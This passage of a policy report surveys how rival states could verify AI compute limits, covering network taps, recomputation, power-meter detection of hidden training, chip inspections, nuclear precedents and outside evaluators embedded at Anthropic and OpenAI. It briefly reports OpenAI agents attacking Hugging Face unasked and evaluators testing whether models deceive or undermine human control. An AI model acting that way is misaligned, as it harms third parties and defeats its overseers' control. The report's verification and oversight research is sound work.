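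Confidential computing, the protected hardware described earlier, combines attestation with encryption. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips offer it, but Harack and colleagues point out that Nvidia did not design the Hopper version to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Most customers can accept this because they worry more about hackers than about their cloud provider taking chips apart. B would have to worry about physical attacks, because A has both the chips and a government's laboratories.

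B also has to trust the chip's design. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody knows how to examine all the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it, or how to prove that two chips are identical. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

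### Recording traffic and recomputing a sample

The off-chip route avoids this problem by monitoring the cables instead of the chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe the recording equipment, and Cankaya published a draft of the whole system in August 2026. It would work like this:

1. A network tap copies all data passing between a group of AI chips and the outside world.
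2. The tap computes a hash of each batch of data and sends B only the hash. This is a cryptographic commitment. B cannot read the data from it, but A cannot later substitute other data without B noticing.
3. A stores the data, along with a record of what each batch was, such as a named model's answers to chatbot users.
4. B picks some of the hashes at random, and A enters the matching data into a trusted cluster, a small group of computers with no uncontrolled connection to the outside.
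5. The cluster confirms that the data match the hashes, repeats the computation and reports whether the result agrees with A's record.

Neither state has to trust a processor made by the other. A glass splitter on the cable to B gives A a copy of everything the tap sends, so A can compute the same hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. In the trusted cluster, A, B and a third party each supply their own computers, which receive the same data, and their outputs have to match before the cluster releases any result. Both states need to inspect only simple optical parts, such as fused glass fibers, which an engineer can examine under a microscope.

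Taps at the edge of a cluster are meant to stop A from getting a forbidden model out, but they do not stop A from training one inside. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, unexplained variation in the answers of a cluster of 200,000 chips could carry 40 megabits of hidden data per second. At that rate, A could send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact recomputation would prevent most of this leakage, but A might want to use a forbidden model only inside the building, for example to do research. To catch that, B would need more evidence from inside the cluster, such as data from taps on the much heavier traffic between chips.

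The scheme also works only if data cannot leave by any other route. Ensuring this would require guards, entry controls, and sensors for radio and sound signals, so the scheme would be far more intrusive than the small amount of data sent to B suggests.

### A neutral data center

Harack and colleagues propose doing the recomputation in a neutral data center that both states build, maintain and secure together. Suppose A has agreed to test whether a new model helps with weapons of mass destruction before releasing it. Equipment in A's data center produces a commitment to the finished model. A then sends the encrypted model to the neutral center, where computers confirm that it matches the commitment. B sends its test questions, also encrypted. The center runs the test and tells both states only whether the model passed.

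A cannot train the model to answer B's questions because A never sees them, and B never sees the model. After the release, B could pick recorded answers at random and have the center recompute them with the model that passed. If the answers matched, B would know that A had released the same model. To verify a cap on training, the center could rerun random stretches of a declared training run and check the number of operations.

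The commitments could come from confidential computing on A's chips or from devices on its network. The rest of the process would be the same, and states could use both so that a flaw in one would not ruin the whole system.

A would mainly worry that B's test program might leak the model through its results. Limiting the results to "pass" or "fail" leaves little room for this. Nuclear researchers used the same principle in CIVET, a system that used simple hardware to analyze radiation from warheads and gave inspectors only a yes or no. The AI version is harder because the computers have to hold the secret model itself and run much more complex programs.

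The two designs also differ in where confidential data goes. Cankaya would put the trusted cluster inside A's data center, so the data never leaves, even encrypted. This means guarding a cluster at every monitored site. One neutral center would be easier to guard, but A would have to send its most valuable models there, and a single breach could expose all of them.

### How many records B has to recompute

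B does not need to repeat all of A's computing. The formula for sampling a chip registry applies to these records too, and gives the following chances of finding at least one false record:

| Records checked | 6 percent false | 1 percent false | 0.1 percent false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 39% | 5% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | Almost 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 63% |
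| 3,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 95% |

The first column fits the earlier example of a 100-megawatt site with 70,000 H100s. At 40 percent of peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the site would perform about 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. A hidden run of 10²⁶ operations would be about 6 percent of that, so about 50 checks would probably expose it if every record covered the same amount of computing. Among a million such chips, the same run would be only 0.4 percent of the total, and B would need about 750 checks. Daily checks would be better than yearly ones, because false records would be much more common while the hidden run was under way.

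This arithmetic assumes that a false record always fails the check and a true one always passes. Suppose one true record in a thousand fails because of a hardware fault or rounding error. B would then expect about three failures in 3,200 checks of an honest state, the same number it would expect if A had falsified 0.1 percent of its records and the check were free of errors. Readers of Cankaya's draft raised the related objection that a cheating state could benefit from frequent false alarms, because the other side would learn to ignore real ones. The draft calls for testing to identify common errors and an agreed procedure for investigating them, but does not specify the procedure.

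Sampling also makes zero-knowledge proofs look less impractical. At the earlier figure of 803 seconds per proof, 100 chips (0.05 percent of a 200,000-chip fleet) could prove about 11,000 answers a day. Cankaya calculates that if all of them passed, B could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the fleet's answers broke the rules. But the 803-second figure is for a fairly small model, and the proofs do not yet reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips.

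### Whether recomputation works

Recomputing an AI model's answer is difficult because chips round numbers, and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model gave 80 different answers to the same request in 1,000 runs, even with deliberate randomness turned off. A verifier has to distinguish these harmless differences from a false record.

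Karvonen and colleagues have the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, the number that determines the random choices a model makes as it writes. The verifier then runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and checks whether that copy would have chosen the same tokens (words and word fragments). More than 98 percent normally match. The check takes less chip time than the original work, because a chip can process finished text three to five times as fast as it can write it.

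The researchers tested three models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, in nine configurations each, and collected about a million tokens per configuration. Some configurations were honest but ran on different chips or software. In others, they made a change, such as compressing the model to 4-bit numbers. The method distinguished the compressed models from honest ones almost perfectly after 300 tokens. A second version, in which the provider also records a small fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, needed only two tokens. The smallest changes were harder to detect when the provider and verifier used different hardware.

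This is good evidence that B could catch A claiming to run one model while running another. It also helps with a training cap, because verified chatbot answers account for computing that A could not have spent on training. It does not show that B could check A's declared training run, because the steps of training depend on one another and a large run involves thousands of chips. A reader of Cankaya's draft warned that requiring computations to repeat exactly would force developers to freeze or rebuild much of their software. Cankaya replied that many inference systems already give identical results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until training checks are ready.

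### What power meters can add

Recomputation checks the records that A provides, while a power meter might reveal work that A left out. Since every operation uses energy, the most computing A could hide is

hidden operations = energy B cannot account for ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

B can measure the total energy accurately but is much less certain how much of it the declared work needed, because that depends on the data, the number format and the chip's settings, all of which A controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured these effects on Nvidia A100 chips and expresses hidden computing as a fraction of what the chips could do at full speed in their declared number format. With power readings alone, the upper limit on this fraction is 1.16, so the readings might rule out almost nothing. The paper also found a specific way to hide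 at least 0.41. If B can recompute the declared work under the same conditions and A accepts further restrictions, the limit falls to 0.059.

This example assumes that the same fractions hold for the site with 70,000 H100s. At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the site could perform about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 30 days. If A could hide 0.41 of that, it could pass the cap in about 40 days. If A could hide only 0.059, it would need about nine months, which would give B much more time to catch it with other checks. Power meters are therefore far more useful together with recomputation than alone.

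A meter might also detect training from patterns in its readings. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and spent five rounds devising ways to disguise training and improving the detector. The method works against a state only if the hardware prevents the chips' owner from falsifying the readings, so it has the same trust problem as attestation.

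Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 instead of using the chip's own readings. They recorded 17 AI models and 25 other workloads for five seconds at a time. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe for 23.4 hours. That detector learned only the declared work, with no examples of AI training to recognize, and raised an alarm at anything else.

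*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, discussed earlier for its prediction about clusters, also tests a meter for a whole facility, using simulated data.

| Test | Equipment | Main result | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings, nine chip types | 98.2% accuracy in identifying training | 43–87% on the hardest disguised cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe, one H200 | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and other work | 48–88% detection of one disguise, or at least 98% with an added rule |
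| Kimpson | Current probe, one H200 | Caught all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds | Can fail without warning if the owner corrupts the reference recordings |
| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Simulated facility meter | Detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with 1% false alarms | Missed up to 13% of runs over a day under the best disguise |

The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. In small experiments reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, the best disguise required 93 to 267 percent more computing to get an equally good model. A detector that sometimes fails could therefore still make a violation slower and more expensive, which would give B more chances to discover it.

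These results are still a long way from a working system. Kimpson recorded one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If 70,000 chips each had a probe with that error rate, B would receive about 190,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too little evidence for a reliable rate. B could also use one probe for a group of chips, but nobody has shown that this works. Kimpson used a tiny model of 168 million parameters. B would also have to make the reference recordings on A's chips and be sure that A is not secretly training at the time. Recordings from a single session did not carry over well to other days.

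### Pilots without published results

The two most relevant pilots are at an earlier stage than these experiments. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo and Lucid Computing (2026) describe their own work but give no results. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building a recomputation system that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200 chips. This would join the recording and checking steps, which researchers have so far mostly studied separately. Amodo is also working on packet hashing, power analysis and ways to prove that a computer's memory has been wiped.

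Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed with racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team, which tries to defeat the protections, controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures. The testbed could therefore be more informative than a company's demonstration of its own product. Amodo's pilot could show that the parts work together at rack scale, but a rack is tiny compared with the 70,000-chip site in the example.

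The field also depends heavily on a few people and machines. Gargiulo used the same H200 equipment, hosted by Amodo, as Kulp and Kimpson, so their results are not fully independent. Cankaya and colleagues designed a recording device that still needs a hardware test. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, so a lack of money is probably not the obstacle.

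### Which route states would find easier to accept

On-chip attestation lets A avoid hosting visitors or foreign monitoring devices. Companies already use confidential computing to protect their data, strong evidence that they accept it from a supplier they trust. Between rivals, however, one side will always have reason to doubt the chip. China may suspect a hidden function in an American-designed chip, as its regulator did in the H20 dispute, and the United States may suspect that Beijing ordered a Chinese designer to falsify its chips' attestation reports.

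Harack and colleagues expect that new on-chip features would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI computing. Existing confidential computing could spread faster, but older chips don't support it and a determined state may be able to defeat it.

Off-chip devices can work with chips that are already installed, and the two states could build them together. Harack and colleagues thought in July 2025 that building them might take as little as several months of focused effort. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of two to three years, including production and installation, now looks more realistic, although no government has made the focused effort that Harack and colleagues had in mind. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

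A would still have a rival's equipment running continuously inside its most valuable buildings. Giving A a copy of every message the equipment sends would ease its fear of hidden functions, and regular inspections would ease B's fear of tampering. These precautions require more visits and guards, so off-chip monitoring is likely to appeal most to a government that is more worried about using foreign chips than about admitting foreign visitors.

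Ordinary network taps are already widely accepted in business. Cankaya notes that Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, used 60 devices to tap and record its network, and that about 100 American service providers have equipment for lawful interception. These examples show that taps are practical in large networks. But the companies are monitoring their own networks or obeying their own government, so the examples are little evidence of whether the United States or China would let the other install a tap.

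The two routes have different unsolved technical problems. For on-chip attestation, Baker and colleagues want a way to check that a scanned chip matches its published design, along with secure designs that outsiders can examine and that chipmakers then adopt. For off-chip devices, they want software that can confirm from recorded traffic that a cluster ran only its declared work, small clusters that both states can physically secure, and server enclosures that resist tampering. Of these off-chip needs, the software matters most for a training cap, because B would have to verify a run spread over thousands of chips, and experiments so far have not come close to that scale.

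A useful next step would be for American and Chinese engineers to build a tap together, install it in a data center in each country and try to defeat it. That would test whether the devices work and whether the two governments would allow them into data centers.

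## On-site inspection of data centers and chip plants

Trusted taps and attestation may take years to develop, but inspectors could start counting chips with today's technology. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work notes that physical access would require a tighter and more detailed agreement. The parties would have to settle which buildings inspectors may enter, how much notice they must give and what they may look at.

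### What inspectors would do

Scher and Thiergart would start from A's own report of where its AI data centers are and which chips they hold. An inspection of one site might then go as follows, with the paperwork taken from a procedure that Avellar and Grunewald propose for exported chips:

1. A sends B an inventory with serial numbers, a plan of the racks and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors.
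2. The inspectors count the chips and compare the serial numbers of a random sample with the inventory.
3. They examine the sampled hardware for tampering and check that its seals are intact.
4. They compare the site's power use with what the declared chips should need.
5. They install their own cameras, aimed at the chips, or check the ones already there.
6. They report any discrepancies, which A has to explain.

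The seals could have unique identifiers and show whether anyone has opened them, like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The power comparison is difficult at a site that mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary ones.

Serial numbers alone are weak evidence because people can forge labels. In the Super Micro smuggling case, prosecutors allege that the scheme included a staged inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check their hosts' credentials and make sure the equipment works. For stronger proof, inspectors could have a running chip attest to its identity while they watch.

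Checking that each chip in the inventory is present can reveal a missing chip but not an unlisted one. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) therefore also describes the reverse check, in which inspectors select chips on the floor and look them up in the inventory. Inspectors would also compare the building with its plans to rule out hidden rooms, and watch the exits during the search. Baker, who later led the study of six verification layers, adapted these methods from nuclear inspections.

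Avellar and Grunewald describe two substitutes that don't require inspectors to enter the building. The first, which they rate as moderately effective, is a video walkthrough in which staff carry a camera and follow the inspector's unpredictable instructions, making it harder to substitute AI-generated footage. The second, which they rate highly, is random return requests, in which the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship selected chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. Data centers already replace failed chips, so the disruption would be small. But the inspected country might not want to reinstall a chip that had spent a week in the inspecting country's embassy.

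### Checking 60 racks out of 10,000

Suppose one of A's data centers has 10,000 racks and 5 percent of them are misdeclared, meaning that their chips are missing or are not the ones A listed. By the same formula as for a chip registry, the chance that 60 randomly chosen racks include at least one of these is

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

At 15 minutes a rack, the work would take one team 15 hours. If all 72 chips were missing from each of the 500 misdeclared racks, A would have 36,000 chips somewhere else. Even if those chips were only as fast as H100s, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 40 days, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of peak speed.

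Smaller diversions are harder to catch. If 1 percent of the racks are misdeclared, 60 checks have only a 45 percent chance of finding one. The 7,200 missing chips would take about 200 days to reach the cap. That leaves time for at least two quarterly visits, and two visits have a combined 70 percent chance of finding a misdeclared rack. To reach 95 percent in one visit, B would have to check about 300 racks.

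The number of visits needed looks manageable. Baker reports that the IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, enough for quarterly visits to about 700 data centers. Baker cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centers worldwide, and presumably far fewer held leading AI chips in 2023.

### Occasional visits and continuous presence

A chip count is certain only for the day of the visit, because the inspected party could move chips out and back before the next one. Scher and Thiergart think routine visits may therefore be too infrequent, in which case the inspecting party would also need cameras and joint control of the doors.

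Continuous monitoring has many precedents. The IAEA collects data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has over 23,000 seals in place, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI. The draft also notes that American meat producers may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. This is a good precedent for stationing officials in private businesses, but these inspectors work for the producers' own government.

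| Arrangement | What B learns about chip numbers | What B learns about chip use |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional visits | Whether the inventory was correct on those days | Very little, unless inspectors also examine activity logs |
| Cameras, seals and monitored doors | Whether anyone has added, removed or altered chips between visits | Whether anyone has changed the cables |
| Resident inspectors | The same as with cameras, but they can investigate at once | Whether chips that should be switched off are off |

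None of these arrangements shows directly what a running chip computes. Inspectors could still learn something about how A uses its chips if the agreement limited how A connects them. Training a large model requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering questions in text requires much less. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to everything outside. The pods could run chatbots but could not efficiently train a large model together.

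Inspectors could verify such limits by examining the network equipment, without reading any code. This may be the most useful check that physical inspection offers for a cap on training. The limits might also prevent legitimate work that moves more data, such as processing images and video. They would become less reliable if developers found ways to train with slower connections.

### Chip plants

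Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, so B could inspect all of them with far fewer people than it would need for data centers. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating a plant's maximum output from its floor area and its number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Inspectors could also take sample chips partway through production to check for security features the agreement requires.

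Baker adds monitored doors, checks on purchases of materials, and instruments that record how much each machine produces. The instruments would give the most precise count, but they might reveal what share of a plant's chips fail testing, which chipmakers prefer to keep secret.

Plant inspections would account only for new chips, so inspectors would have to look elsewhere for the 20 million that already exist. The inspections also raise a diplomatic problem, because TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore depend on the cooperation of a government that China does not recognize.

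### Inspections that rivals have accepted

The Soviet Union refused for decades to let American inspectors into its military sites, but it accepted inspections in the INF Treaty. In 1991, START I extended them to long-range missiles, where the stakes were higher. Baker finds that IAEA inspections also expanded gradually, having at first covered only research reactors. According to an IAEA history that Baker quotes, states would once have regarded short-notice inspections as "inadmissible infractions of national sovereignty". A government's refusal today is therefore weak evidence of what it will accept in twenty years, though diplomats negotiating over AI may not have that much time.

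New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed 18 short-notice inspections a year. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, ten could take place at missile, submarine and bomber bases, and eight at sites that held only non-deployed weapons and equipment. At a base, the inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads as long as inspectors could still count them. Chip inspectors could work in much the same way, because they also need to count the chips rather than learn how they are designed.

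The two countries agreed to halt the inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic. Russia rejected American efforts to restart them in 2022 and suspended the treaty in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's main limits, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes a finding that it may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Some observers called the treaty a "zombie" even before it expired in February 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

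Inspections of data centers could likewise stop in a crisis, when the temptation to race would be strongest. START I let a party suspend nearly all verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces in an emergency. Missile arsenals change slowly, so the United States could lose access for several years and still estimate Russia's forces fairly well. But a data center the size of the one in Abilene could break the cap hundreds of times in that period.

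The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer model for private companies, because its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants. According to Wasil and colleagues, the inspectors tour the plant, draw up a plan, carry out the inspection and review the plant's records. They inspect more intensively where the chemicals are more dangerous. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a short-notice challenge inspection.

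In a challenge inspection, the Chemical Weapons Convention's managed access rules let the host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The host can also limit chemical tests to whether a listed substance is present. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way. A data center operator could similarly switch off screens, cover unrelated equipment and let inspectors choose a few halls at random instead of walking through all of them.

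Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention show that governments will open private plants to international inspectors. The evidence for challenge inspections is weaker, since no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. States have agreed to managed access in these inspections but have little experience using it when a state is suspected of cheating.

### Lessons from nuclear verification

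Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable obstacles to AI treaties would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame. Researchers would have to develop ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, at an acceptable cost. States would also need to set up a limited inspection system early, with legal powers they could expand quickly if they became more worried about AI.

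The strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, although violations could have gone undiscovered. An earlier system failed badly in Iraq, where IAEA inspectors checked declared sites while a secret weapons program operated in adjacent buildings. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the program, the agency negotiated agreements called Additional Protocols, which give it more power to look for undeclared activity. It still relies on intelligence agencies for tips, as it did in Syria, North Korea and Iran. B's inspectors would have to do the same because they can't search every warehouse in A.

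The IAEA judges a country's compliance about once a year by comparing the country's own reports, the results of inspections, and other information such as news articles and tips from governments. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, matches 24 tools from this process with possible equivalents for AI and discusses three of them in detail:

| Tool | Feasibility | Reason |
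|---|---|---|
| Public database of news, research and company announcements | High | Researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reports by AI developers | Medium | Some already publish similar information, but they could stop |
| Itemized inventory of each data center's hardware | Low | It requires a central body with the power to demand it |

The low rating for inventories is a problem for physical inspection, because an inspector without an inventory has nothing to check the chips against. But Krawec is considering inventories reported to an international authority. Two countries could exchange inventories directly, as the United States and Russia did with their missile lists, without waiting for an AI equivalent of the IAEA.

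Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments first audit data centers at home and later try out international inspections, with only participants allowed to buy the most advanced chips. That restriction would give chip importers a good reason to join, but it would matter much less to a country that makes its own chips.

### How far the comparison with nuclear sites holds

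On-site inspection works better for a limit on the number of chips, or for a halt in which most chips are switched off, than for a cap on training, because chips can be used to break a training cap without leaving their declared racks. A banned missile, by contrast, is a violation wherever inspectors find it. Nuclear fuel is more like chips because it also has legal uses, but a state has to take it out of the reactor or plant to use it in a weapon, and inspectors can notice that it is gone.

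Commercial data centers are also difficult to inspect because a single building may serve many companies whose contracts promise confidentiality, and the operator may not know what those companies are computing. Inspectors who only count hardware do not need that information. Scher and Thiergart consider access to code far more sensitive, since it can expose a model's design and its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They write that in some futures, governments might guard this information as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons.

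Counting chips still reveals how much computing power state A has and where it is, and an inspector beside a rack may see how its chips are connected. Baker replies that states have accepted similar risks before. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and other states have allowed inspectors and cameras near sensitive centrifuge designs. The hosts took precautions such as escorting inspectors, checking their equipment and forbidding live video feeds. In 1998 the IAEA reported no substantiated leak of confidential inspection data since 1970. That was the agency's assessment of itself, however, and it may not reassure a government that remembers how the CIA penetrated the inspection teams in Iraq.

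Military work is the hardest case for on-site inspection. One answer is to house it separately, and New START is a partial precedent. The treaty banned converting missile-defense silos to hold nuclear missiles, so, according to the Arms Control Association, inspectors had no need to enter them. A country could similarly keep its military computing in buildings that the other side may not inspect.

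But converting a silo takes construction work, while a chip can switch from military planning to a forbidden training run in minutes. B could safely leave the military buildings uninspected only if they held few chips. About 4,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in a year, and a major power's armed forces would probably want many more.

For larger military sites, B's inspectors could stay outside and check only what passes through the gate. INF Treaty monitors did this at missile plants they were not allowed to enter. But AI chips are much smaller than missiles and fit in a backpack, so A would have to let B's inspectors search its soldiers' bags as well as its trucks.

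## Access that AI companies have given to outside evaluators

To check whether a developer has tested its new model properly, someone has to examine the model, the records of its training and the work of the people who built it. B's inspectors could not find this out by searching every bag that leaves a data center. In 2026 several American companies began letting outsiders examine some of these things. Their terms show how much a developer will reveal to an evaluator it has chosen itself.

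### From finished models to daily work

Outside testing began with models that were nearly ready for release. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company said the testers of its o3 model included the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, the Berkeley nonprofit METR, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers.

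In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that outsiders usually test a model too late, because it can do harm while its developer is still using it internally, long before release. Much also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model, which a test of the model alone does not examine. Apollo's main example is an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. The problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test a model.

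METR tried a deeper kind of access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it examine their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text the models produce before answering. The companies could redact information or withdraw. METR said the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

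### METR's staff at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work.

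Anthropic gave METR's six-member team company equipment, workspace, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has. METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic cannot veto them (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions of certain sensitive material (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

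METR's most detailed findings came out on November 5. It had investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, work that took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmark results, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). About nine of the eleven weeks came before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, so the assessment only partly tests it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

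METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement, a score that combines many benchmarks, had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

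METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. This matters for any agreement that relies on counting chips, because B could have tracked every chip Anthropic used without learning why its models were improving faster. METR needed internal data and conversations with staff to find that out.

Access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report in August, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public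 statement was not false, but an outsider who saw only that version would have known less about how close the company was to doubling its research speed.

The distinction mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

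METR had also criticized Anthropic's previous risk report, from February (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but only because it had other evidence, including its own tests. It considered the report's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". The miscount was minor, but a testing rule depends on someone being able to find such errors.

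### What Anthropic removed

For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its own findings depended on that material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to prevent confidential information from helping other AI developers move faster. METR found some redactions difficult to describe without revealing what they covered.

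An October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had stricter terms. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic nevertheless made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The most likely explanation is that they had seen much less. An evaluator with deeper access learns more that the company wants to keep secret, so the published report may contain a better-informed conclusion but less of the evidence for it.

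This exchange is useful mainly to readers who trust METR, because the evidence others would need to check its judgment is missing.

### Payment and independence

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic has a different arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, which will also provide embedded evaluators. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic is paying Accenture and that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

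An evaluator that refuses payment may still not be independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside if it had to be as independent as the law requires financial auditors to be.

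Gyges wrote this before the six evaluators started work. METR has since published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, which is some evidence that its ties have not silenced it. The point about authority still holds, because Anthropic could end METR's access, and a bank has no such power over its supervisor.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. On November 16, the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

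| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can see | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data and records; monitoring systems | It needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what employees tell it |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | Versions of the model from that run, with transcripts and monitoring records | The first phase covers only this run |
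| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior | A handful of models and their raw reasoning; selected tests; many transcripts | It cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | How models work internally, to monitor and correct training | The models' internal calculations | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's team of six will stay for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December. None of the four had published results from these agreements by December 5, so the terms are the only evidence so far.

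Those terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves each Transluce employee who takes part and decides on every request for more access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

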